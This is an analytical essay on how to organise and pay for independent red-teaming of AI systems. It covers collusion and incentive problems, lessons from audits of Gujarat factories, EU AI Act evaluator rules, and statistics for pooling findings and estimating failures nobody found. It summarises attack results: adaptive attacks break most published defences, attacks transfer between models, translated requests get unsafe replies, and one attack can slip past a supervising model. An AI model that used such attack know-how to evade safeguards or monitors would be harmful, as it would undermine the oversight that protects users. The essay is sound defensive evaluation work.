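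When duplicate findings share a reward, a validator can approve a finding and leak it to a friend, who submits it as an independent duplicate. Under Code4rena's factor of 0.85, the real finder would then get about $212 instead of $500, and the friend would get the same amount. Timestamps don't prevent this, because honest duplicates also arrive late. The organiser could pay only for duplicates that arrived before a validator first opened the original report, but some honest people would lose their share. It could instead keep all reports sealed until submissions close, but red teamers would then get no feedback during the exercise, and at half an hour per check, the 12 validators would need about a week to work through 1,000 reports.

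### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An organiser that wants a developer's next contract may be lenient even without an agreement to collude. Factories and their pollution auditors are in a similar position. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform of that relationship in Gujarat, India.

From 1996 on, factories there with a high potential for pollution had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in its water and air. The regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Factories reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile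 plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, picked at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900 or so, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
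- Engineering colleges, which couldn't compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The more accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per factory, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed the same.

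Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of the other factories, without telling their auditors beforehand.

| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit: audits compared with rechecks | 29 percentage points more | 5 points more |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
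| Dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between audits and rechecks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the dust limit, but 59% of the readings from rechecks were above it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit for a factory in the reformed group than for one outside it. The result therefore can't be explained by better firms joining the reform.

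About six months after the last audits, the factories in the reformed group also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average drop is less certain because it depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% roughly halves it.

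Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped, but the researchers didn't vary it at random. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could take higher pay and still misreport if nobody rechecked their work. They could still win business by being lenient if they weren't randomly assigned, and even assigned auditors will skip measurements that their fee doesn't cover.

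They estimate that the reform, including cleaner equipment, costs about $1,300 per factory and brings $7,300 in benefits, but call these figures tentative. They also warn that over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might begin to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI testing

The old Gujarat system closely resembles one in which a developer hires its own organiser, so the reform is a plausible model for AI testing. A regulator or common fund could assign organisers at random, pay them a flat fee and recheck some of their verdicts. The low audit prices are also a warning sign. If checking 1,000 reports costs $15,000, an organiser that offers to do it for $5,000 probably doesn't plan to check them properly.

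Rechecking the search itself is harder, because two honest red teams can attack the same chatbot for a month and find different failures, whereas two honest auditors measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. A new finding by a second team doesn't prove the first was lenient, and basing accuracy pay on such comparisons would punish bad luck. In the invented programme, an outsider could instead rejudge 20% of the 830 rejected reports for about $2,500. To test the search, a regulator could give the organiser a version of the system with a few known failures and check whether they appear in the results. But the developer would have to build that version, and red teamers would spend time finding failures that are already known.

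AI testing also has fewer participants than the Gujarat reform, which could draw on dozens of audit firms for hundreds of factories. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for AI companies, opens with a statement in which the experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under its strictest rules. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Commission's AI Office selected 20 experienced organisations for a workshop on outside testing in July 2026. In such a small field, an organiser can expect to meet the same developer again even if a lottery assigns the work.

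Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need time to learn what they are auditing. An AI evaluator may also need weeks to learn a complex system, so the same evaluator could stay with a developer for several model releases, though this gives the two more time to become friendly.

The dirtiest factories cleaned up under a regulator that was willing to cut off their power. Making reports about an AI system more truthful may change little if nobody can force the developer to act on them.

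### Developers who win back their own rewards

A developer that pays for findings can recover some of the money through red teamers who secretly work for it. Suppose it already knows of 80 failures from its own tests and has accomplices report them on the first day. At $500 each, it gets back $40,000 of the $85,000 in rewards. It can choose failures that outsiders would soon have found anyway and keep quiet about the rest. If only the first finder is paid, honest red teamers who find the same failures later earn nothing, and many will give up.

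The organiser can check identities, exclude the developer's staff and contractors, and ask everyone to declare their interests. It can also require the developer to hand over a sealed list of known failures before testing starts, and refuse to pay for reports of those failures. The seal prevents the developer from adding an embarrassing finding to the list later. Red teamers who unknowingly work on a listed failure would miss out on the reward, so the organiser should give them some compensation. A dishonest developer could still leave failures off the list for its accomplices to report.

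*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) analyses the same problem in blockchain systems. A "proposer" posts a result and backs it with a deposit. Anyone can challenge the result and can win part of the deposit by proving it wrong. These challengers correspond to red teamers, and the proposer corresponds to a developer that stakes its own money on a claim, for example that its assistant never pays out more than $50 without approval.

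The model requires that honest challengers do not expect to lose money and that a cheating proposer and its accomplices together lose at least a set share of the deposit.

A reward for a single winner can fail the first requirement in two ways. If the proposer sells the right to go first, an accomplice can outbid everyone, because the payment goes back to the proposer. Honest challengers then never win, and they lose what they spent searching. If an outsider sells that right, competing bids raise the price until the winner has almost nothing left to cover the cost of searching. A cheating proposer may also have a head start, because it can prepare the proof before it publishes the false result. A developer that has tested its own system has the same advantage.

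A fair draw among everyone with a valid proof avoids the bidding, but the prize has to grow with the number of searchers. Each of *N* challengers has a 1/*N* chance of winning, so they break even only if

prize ≥ *N* × cost of searching + cost of presenting the proof.

If searching costs $150 and presenting the proof costs almost nothing, 200 challengers need a prize of $30,000, and 400 need $60,000.

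Lee and colleagues propose paying every challenger with a valid proof an equal share and destroying the rest of the deposit. Let *D* be the deposit, *s* the share of it that goes to challengers, *c* each challenger's total cost, *A* the number of accomplices and *r* the share of the deposit that the cheats must lose. Honest challengers break even if *sD*/*N* ≥ *c*. The accomplices recover *sA*/*N* of the deposit, so this fraction can't exceed 1 − *r*. Together, the two conditions require

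*D* ≥ *cA* / (1 − *r*).

With 200 challengers, costs of $150 each, 20 accomplices and a required loss of 95%, the deposit has to be at least

150 × 20 / 0.05 = $60,000.

Half of it goes to the challengers, who get $150 each, and half is lost for good. The 20 accomplices recover $3,000, or 5%.

The formula doesn't contain *N*, which Lee and colleagues present as a major advantage. But it holds only while there is money left to destroy:

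| Challengers | Paid out | Destroyed | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $15,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| 200 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 400 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| 800 | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |

Having several winners means there is no single winning place for anyone to buy or seize. It doesn't make the search cheaper, because the total payout grows with the number of challengers, just as it does in a fair draw.

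The organiser also has to know roughly how many accomplices there are, so the design depends on identity checks. If the developer ran 100 secret accounts instead of 20, the $30,000 would be split 280 ways, and each share would fall to $107. The accomplices would recover about 18% of the deposit, and honest challengers would no longer cover their costs.

Equal pay for every successful challenger also conflicts with cutting rewards for duplicates. Under the factor of 0.85, ten people who report the same failure share only 23% of the full reward, whereas Lee and colleagues want every successful challenger to cover their costs. Equal pay is meant to keep a proposer from shutting out honest challengers. In a search for unknown failures, $30,000 buys 60 findings at $500 each, and it would be wasteful to pay 200 people to prove the same one. The deposit suits a specific and important promise by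 the developer, such as a promise that it has repaired a dangerous failure. An organiser could use both rules, with a separate pool of money for each.

The model also assumes that a valid proof settles the matter. A payment log can settle a dispute over the promise about refunds. But if a panel has to decide whether a reply is harmful, the developer may keep its deposit by winning over the panel, however many challengers there are.

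Destroying money is also hard to justify to a sponsor. That half could instead pay for tests of other companies' systems, as long as the developer doesn't benefit from them.

### Who should pay for independent testing

In their 2024 policy brief, Rehse and colleagues argue that developers should pay for testing but have no control over the organiser, red teamers or validators. They compare this to financial audits, which companies buy from outside firms. Their main argument is that a developer whose bill rises with each finding has a reason to test thoroughly before the programme starts. In the invented programme, repairing 70 of 170 failures beforehand would save the developer $35,000. They also argue that companies should bear the social costs of the risks they create. To protect small firms, governments could offer them cheaper capital or grants for testing.

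The comparison with financial audits is weak because Duflo and colleagues say that the financial accounting market has the same conflict of interest they found in Gujarat. A bill that rises with findings can make the conflict worse, because the developer would also save $35,000 by hiring an organiser that overlooks 70 failures.

A common fund could preserve the incentive to test early without letting the developer choose the organiser. The developer would pay the fund for each valid finding, and the fund would assign an organiser at random and pay it a flat fee. The developer would still prefer fewer findings, but it couldn't reward the organiser for reporting fewer. However, developers could put pressure on whoever runs the fund instead.

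The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. It objects that safety claims about AI rely entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators that companies select. This is overstated, since public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, but the Gujarat experiment supports the concern about companies choosing their evaluators.

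Changing who pays doesn't remove every conflict. Bak-Coleman criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also allows the Forum's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An organiser could require people to disclose such ties and ban them from working for the developer for a year or two after a test. But the field has so few specialists that a ban would make it harder to recruit good people.

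In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, and for developers to use several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. A developer would then have to win over every organisation to hide a failure, but it would have to pay for and support several teams.

### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, lists the Commission's powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

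The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that pose systemic risks. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why no outsider took part.

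The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. But the company still picks the evaluator, and the code doesn't require random assignment or payment from a common fund. It's unclear what share of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as financially dependent. The AI Office is working on a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence, and participants in the July workshop suggested criteria for financial independence.

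The code gives evaluators more protection once a model is on the market. Companies must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model falls under the exception for similar or safer ones. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential data. They also can't normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These protections make it harder for a developer to suppress what outsiders find, though the developer still sets the criteria for who gets access.

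The Commission can also bypass the developer's choice of evaluator by appointing independent experts to test a model, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 92* of the Act. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission chooses the experts. It must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Experts have to declare their interests and stay independent throughout their appointment. The company can object to an expert but doesn't choose them. The Commission can also have the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers try.

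Even an independent tester works partly with the developer's definitions. Martino Lena points out that companies don't have to separately disclose their choices about what counts as safe or when to stop testing. A company that stops after two weeks without new findings may therefore look as careful as one that continues for two months. Martino Lena proposes a public list of these choices, which would let outsiders see them while leaving the decisions to companies.

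Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on evaluators who work there. Such teams would learn more about a system than visiting evaluators could. But Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Rotating evaluators between companies might help, although Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same factory didn't prevent false reports.

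## Combining results from different testers and methods

Several testers are harder to corrupt than one, and they may also find more failures, as long as they don't all miss the same ones. If three methods each catch 60% of a system's failures and their misses are independent, a failure escapes all three with a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%, so together they catch 93.6%. If all three miss the same failures, together they still catch only 60%.

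Most combinations fall in between, because some failures are hard for every method to find. If each method catches 90% of the easy half of the failures and 30% of the hard half, it still catches 60% overall, but the three together catch only about 83%. Nearly all the failures they miss are in the hard half. A fourth method of the same kind would raise the total to 88%. A method that caught 60% of the hard failures and none of the easy ones would raise it to 93%, even though it would catch only 30% of all failures on its own, compared with 60% for each of the others.

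People who review the same code separately miss different things. When researchers hired 30 web developers to look for security flaws in a small web application, none found all seven known flaws, but a random 15 of them would together have found all seven about 95% of the time. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, so the researchers couldn't have got the same result by hiring one veteran.

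### Recruiting new people

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. Within a single programme, the frequency of a researcher's *k*th bug was proportional to *k*<sup>−1.85</sup>, so a tenth bug was about 1.4% as common as a first. Rewards rose with each further bug, but not fast enough to make up for this drop in frequency. Across all the programmes, a tenth bug was about 9% as common as a first, which gives researchers a good reason to move on to another company's software.

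The total number of bugs found in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers would find 2.14 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues think this is because each person has a particular mix of skills and habits of mind, and finds little more once they have used it up. They advise programmes to focus on recruiting new people instead of keeping those who have already done well. They also doubt that a bounty should double as a recruitment test, because people who don't expect a job offer may lose interest.

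The figure of 1.10 comes from comparing different programmes, so it doesn't show what would happen if one programme doubled its crowd. A large company with a lot of software attracts more researchers and has more bugs to find. The fall in each person's findings is more useful to an organiser. In the invented programme, it would be a reason to keep 40 of the 200 places for people who join in the last week.

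### People, programs and fixed attacks

In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people as a group beat an automated attacker, but the automated attacker did better than two of the three individuals who tried every shared scenario. A fixed attack from an existing test set failed in all of those scenarios.

The same study tested 12 published defences against misuse of language models. Most of their designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Fixed attacks take little effort to run and can show that an old weakness has returned, but they help little in finding new ones.

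Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes an attacking model trained against models that were learning to resist it. On scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the attacking model found more working attacks than the human participants had. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack for each scenario. So organisers can no longer assume that people will beat programs at a well-defined task.

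Someone still has to define the task, though, and those scenarios already came with a goal and a place to insert the attack. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) distinguishes searching a fixed list of harms, for which programs are the right tool, from adding to the list. Adding to it usually takes someone who knows a setting that the list's writers didn't think of.

People and programs can also work together. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 people eight hours each to break into a test network, and let one member of each matched pair use a language model. Those with the model made 15.3 valid findings on average, and those without it made 5.6. The researchers also let the model work alone with the same time limit.

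| Testers | Different flaws found |
|---|---|
| 20 people with the model | 104 |
| 20 people without it | 62 |
| The model alone | 22 |
| All of them together | 128 |

People with the model and people without it found 120 flaws between them, including 46 that both groups found. The other eight in the catalogue must have come from the model working alone, even though it never got into the internal part of the network. Sixteen flaws turned up only among people without the model, and 11 of those were of high or critical severity. The highest individual score also went to someone without the model. An organiser who had kept only the most productive of the three methods, people with the model, would have missed 24 of the 128 flaws.

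However, 15 of the 20 people who used the model tested something outside the permitted scope, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't use it.

### Blind spots that testers share

If most red teamers in an exercise rely on the same language model, the organiser gets fewer independent searches than there are participants. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 13 of the people with a language model reached the internal network, and 12 of them got in through the same application. Two people without the model found another way in, which nobody with the model managed to use. The organiser could ask which tools people use, and reserve some places for those who use a different model or none.

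The systems under test share weaknesses too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes what happened when attacks that had worked on one model in the 2025 agent competition were tried on the others. Attacks that had broken the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones as well, and models from the same developer often failed in similar ways. The researchers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. Models failed on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours after a single attempt, and most failed on nearly all of them within ten attempts.

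An organiser who tests several systems can save money by searching for attacks on the most robust one first, then trying each successful attack on the rest. But the organiser shouldn't count an attack that works on 22 models as 22 findings. A company that uses a second model to supervise the first should choose one from a different developer, or a single attack may get past both.

Testers who speak the same language may all miss what happens in another. Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests in English to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and got no unsafe replies. The same requests, machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, produced 35 unsafe replies out of 375, or 9.3%. Another model labelled the replies and no native speakers checked the labels, so the exact rate is doubtful. Still, testing only in English would not have revealed the problem.

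Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. Decades later, a study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal. More tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed this.

### Which alarms to accept

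Pooling testers' findings also pools their mistakes. Among the 30 developers who reviewed the web application, those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which an automated judge flagged 312 possible failures, of which human checkers confirmed only 19. At $15 a check, reviewing all 312 would have cost about $246 per confirmed failure.

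An organiser can accept an alarm from any tester, wait for a majority, or give more weight to the testers it has reason to trust. To compare these rules, suppose three methods screen the same 1,000 sessions with the shop assistant, 100 of which contain a failure. One method checks the organiser's log and the other two are language models. Each catches 60% of the failures. The log check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, and each model wrongly flags 5%. All errors are independent.

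| Accept a session if | Failures caught | False alarms | Cost of checking by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method flags it | 94 | 89 | $2,730 |
| At least two flag it (majority) | 65 | 2 | $1,010 |
| The log check or both models flag it (weighted) | 74 | 3 | $1,160 |
| All three flag it | 22 | 0 | $320 |

The weighted rule catches nine more failures than the majority rule, for one more false alarm, because it takes into account how much each alarm is worth. The log check is 600 times as likely to flag a failure as a harmless session (60% against 0.1%). For a model the ratio is only 12. Silence counts as evidence too. A model stays silent on 40% of failures and 95% of harmless sessions, a ratio of 0.42. The organiser starts with the odds of a failure, here 1 to 9, and multiplies them by the ratio for each method. If the log check flags a session and both models stay silent, the odds are

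1/9 × 600 × 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 11.8,

which is a 92% chance of a real failure. If only one of the models flags it, the chance is 18%.

Accepting any alarm, rather than using the weighted rule, finds 19 more failures but requires 105 more checks, so each extra check has about an 18% chance of finding a failure. At $15 per check, each extra failure costs about $82, which is a good price for an organiser who pays $500 for a typical finding. The organiser should therefore accept any alarm if a person will check each one before payment. The weighted rule is better when nobody will check.

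To set the weights, the organiser needs a sample of sessions that people have already judged. Multiplying the ratios is wrong if the methods make the same mistakes. If the two models were one model under two names, a second alarm would add no information, but the formula would multiply the odds by 12 again.

A majority vote makes sense only among testers who have judged the same thing. If one red teamer in 200 reports a failure, the other 199 shouldn't be counted as votes against it, because most of them never tried that input. Yu and colleagues used voting appropriately, to rate how severe each flaw was. Two experts separately rated all 128 flaws and agreed on 115. A third then joined them to settle the other 13 by discussion and majority vote.

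Repeated runs of the same program are harder to combine. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), language models searched the same code for flaws five times with identical instructions. Of the 161 findings that a conventional scanner hadn't made, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 in all five. Claude was much more consistent on findings the scanner had also made, repeating 134 of 158 in every run. A majority rule would have removed the 80 without anyone checking whether they were real. Some probably were, since the researchers, who work for the company that sells the scanner, traced one of the models' discoveries to a likely gap in their product.

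### Estimating how many failures nobody found

No rule for accepting alarms can reveal failures that nobody reported, but capture-recapture can estimate how many there are. Ecologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In red teaming, the first team's findings serve as the marked fish, and the estimate depends on how many of them a second team also finds.

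Suppose one team finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If those 40 were no easier for it than any others, it has found about 30% of all failures, and since it found 30, there must be about 100. In general, if the teams find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> failures with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

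Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 remain unfound.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. Chapman's formula, a common correction, adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 97. The usual 95% range runs from about 65 to 129, so about 7 to 71 failures could still be undiscovered.

Yu and colleagues' counts allow a partial test on real data. Their two groups found 104 and 62 flaws, with 46 in common, which suggests about 140 in all. Together the groups found 120, so about 20 remained undiscovered. The model working alone found eight flaws that both groups had missed. That fits the estimate, but nobody knows how many flaws the network had.

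The method's estimate can be too high or too low. In every case in the following table, there are 100 failures, of which one team finds 40 and the other finds 30.

| How the teams search | Failures in common | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Actually unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| With the same methods | 20 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Avoiding each other's findings | 6 | 200 | 136 | 36 |

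Teams that use the same methods find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones. Because their results overlap so much, the organiser believes the search is nearly finished when half of the failures remain. Paying testers for new failures and giving them lists of known ones reduces the overlap, which helps the search but makes the estimate of remaining failures too high. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is.

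Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how badly a shared weakness can distort such an estimate. Theodoro used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from incomplete logs, in a test where the true number was known. When the estimate used two logs that lost records in the same outages, its 95% range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a third record of a different kind, which showed the state of the system after the agents had finished, raised this to 269 runs. (Theodoro had set aside 23 further runs, and counting them all as misses would lower the second result from 97% to 90%.) Across the study's experiments, there was no sign in a bad estimate that it was bad, so an organiser has to judge the teams' independence from how they work. For red teaming, pairing a human team with an automated one would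 probably be better than comparing two human teams with the same training.

Mistakes in matching findings also distort the estimate. If validators miss four of the 12 matches between the teams' findings, the overlap drops to eight and the estimate rises from 100 to 150. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) mentions the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" individuals that nobody ever catches again. Fake findings also inflate the estimate, which would rise from 100 to 131 if each team added five. A red teamer who joins both teams through Sybil accounts lowers the estimate, because reporting the same failures twice raises the overlap.

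*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that the method doesn't work for fuzzing, a kind of automated testing in which a program feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs. The paper's reasons are that it often isn't clear whether two crashes have the same cause, and that the searches aren't independent. Both objections also apply to language models. An organiser can weaken them, but not remove them, by writing a rule for duplicates and keeping teams separate.

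### A blind phase before the coordinated one

Coordination changes how much teams' findings overlap, so an organiser who wants an estimate should let people search independently first. During this phase, red teamers shouldn't see each other's findings or earn anything extra for novelty, and the organiser has to pay both teams in full when they find the same failure, so that people still report duplicates. Afterwards, the organiser can publish the list of failures found and start paying for novelty.

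The invented programme could do this in its first two weeks, before the table of findings comes out, while 100 of the red teamers search wherever they like. The organiser could divide them at random into two groups of 50. At 8.5 hours per person and 20 hours per finding, each group would make about 21 valid findings. If both groups found four of the same failures, the organiser would pay an extra $2,000 for the duplicates, and the estimated total would be about 96 failures, with a range from the 38 already found to about 156.

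That estimate is too vague to be of much use. It is also probably too low, because two random halves of one crowd share the same blind spots. The organiser could instead compare the whole crowd with an automated attacker, which would produce more findings from two less similar searches. If there are enough minor and severe failures, the organiser should estimate each separately, because minor ones are usually easier to find and would dominate a single total.

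*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions two other ways to get an estimate. An organiser can plant known flaws and count how many the testers find. If they find six out of ten, they may have found about 60% of the real flaws too, provided the planted ones are as hard to find as the real ones. The organiser can also leave one team's findings unrepaired and see whether a later team finds them again. But if customers are already using the system, it is hard to defend leaving a severe failure in place to get an estimate.

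### Repairing and retesting

A developer who trains a system to refuse only the attacks that testers have reported may leave it open to others. Nasr and colleagues attacked three defences that relied on training against known attacks, and broke each of them in at least 96% of cases. An organiser therefore needs to check whether a repair has removed the weakness or only blocked the reported attacks.

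A retest should start by rerunning the original attacks several times, because an attack that works only sometimes can fail by chance and make it look as if the developer has fixed the flaw. If an attack used to work half the time, ten failed attempts in a row are good evidence of a repair. If it worked one time in twenty, ten failed attempts in a row would happen 60% of the time without any repair, and the organiser would need 59 to bring that chance below 5%. Automating the attacks makes this many attempts inexpensive. *CART* (2026) describes an automated tester that keeps a growing record of past failures, and suggests retesting them whenever the model or application changes.

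The best automated attacker depends on the task. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that one model completed the whole attack in 85% of its runs, while another did so in 56% but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. The first would be better for checking a repair, and the second for finding a way around it.

The organiser should also keep some attacks secret. It could tell the developer about every failure, so that no known danger goes unreported, but hold back a quarter of the inputs that cause them. If the repaired system resists 95% of the inputs the developer has seen but only 40% of the withheld ones, the repair has not fully fixed the underlying weakness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a plan to run its benchmark as a private leaderboard and update it with attacks from later competitions. A private set needs updating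 because the developer learns a little about its contents from each score, which makes the set less useful over time.

Neither old nor secret attacks can show whether the repair has created a new weakness, so the last step is to bring in people who haven't tested the system before. In the invented programme, these would be the 40 who join in the final week. They should know what the developer changed, because real attackers will adapt to the defence. Their findings should go into the next round of repairs.

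Automated attackers also need replacing. OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 against successive versions of its attacking model, which it also uses to measure their robustness. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 is OpenAI's most robust model so far against planted instructions. However, a model's resistance to the attacker it trained against is weak evidence that it will resist others, so the organiser of an outside test should use a different attacker.

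### When to stop, and what a run without findings means

An organiser with money left has to decide whether further searching is worthwhile. *STADS* (2018), which applies ecologists' methods to software testing, uses a simple estimate of the chance that the next test reveals something new. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. The same idea works for valid reports from a blind phase. If 85 reports covered 65 failures, and only one person had reported each of 51 of them, the chance that the next valid report is new would be

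51 / 85 = 60%.

At $500 per report, each new failure would cost about $830. If the chance that a report reveals a new failure later fell to 10%, that cost would rise to $5,000, and the organiser could stop once it exceeded what a new failure is worth to it. The formula assumes that the next reports come from the same kind of search as the earlier ones, so a low chance means that this group has little left to find. Maillart and colleagues' results suggest bringing in new people at that point. The organiser should stop only if they don't find much either.

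A search that finds nothing is still useful, because it helps estimate the effort an attacker would need. Suppose testers spend 300 hours on one area without a valid finding. If their chance of success is the same in every hour, the organiser can be 95% confident that they would need at least 100 hours per failure on average, or $2,500 of work at $25 an hour. This doesn't prove that the system is safe, because 1,000 attackers with the same skills could still find up to 100 failures if each spent ten hours on it.

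The 300 hours also don't show how many failures exist. There could be one that is fairly easy to find, or hundreds that are almost impossible to find. The result applies only to testers with the same skills, tools, languages and instructions. For example, Gaikwad's 75 English requests produced no unsafe replies, which was a correct result, but only about English.

A run can also end with no accepted reports because pay was low or validators were lazy. Before an organiser reports that nobody found anything, it should check how validators did on the planted valid cases and have someone recheck a sample of the rejected reports.

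For the same reason, an organiser should publish details of the testing effort along with the findings. Readers need to know how many people took part, how many hours and attempts they spent on each kind of failure, what they earned, which languages and tools they used, and how much they knew about the defences. Tava recommends tracking the variety of attacks as well as their success rate, since 1,000 failed attempts using one trick are much weaker evidence than 1,000 failed attempts using different tricks.
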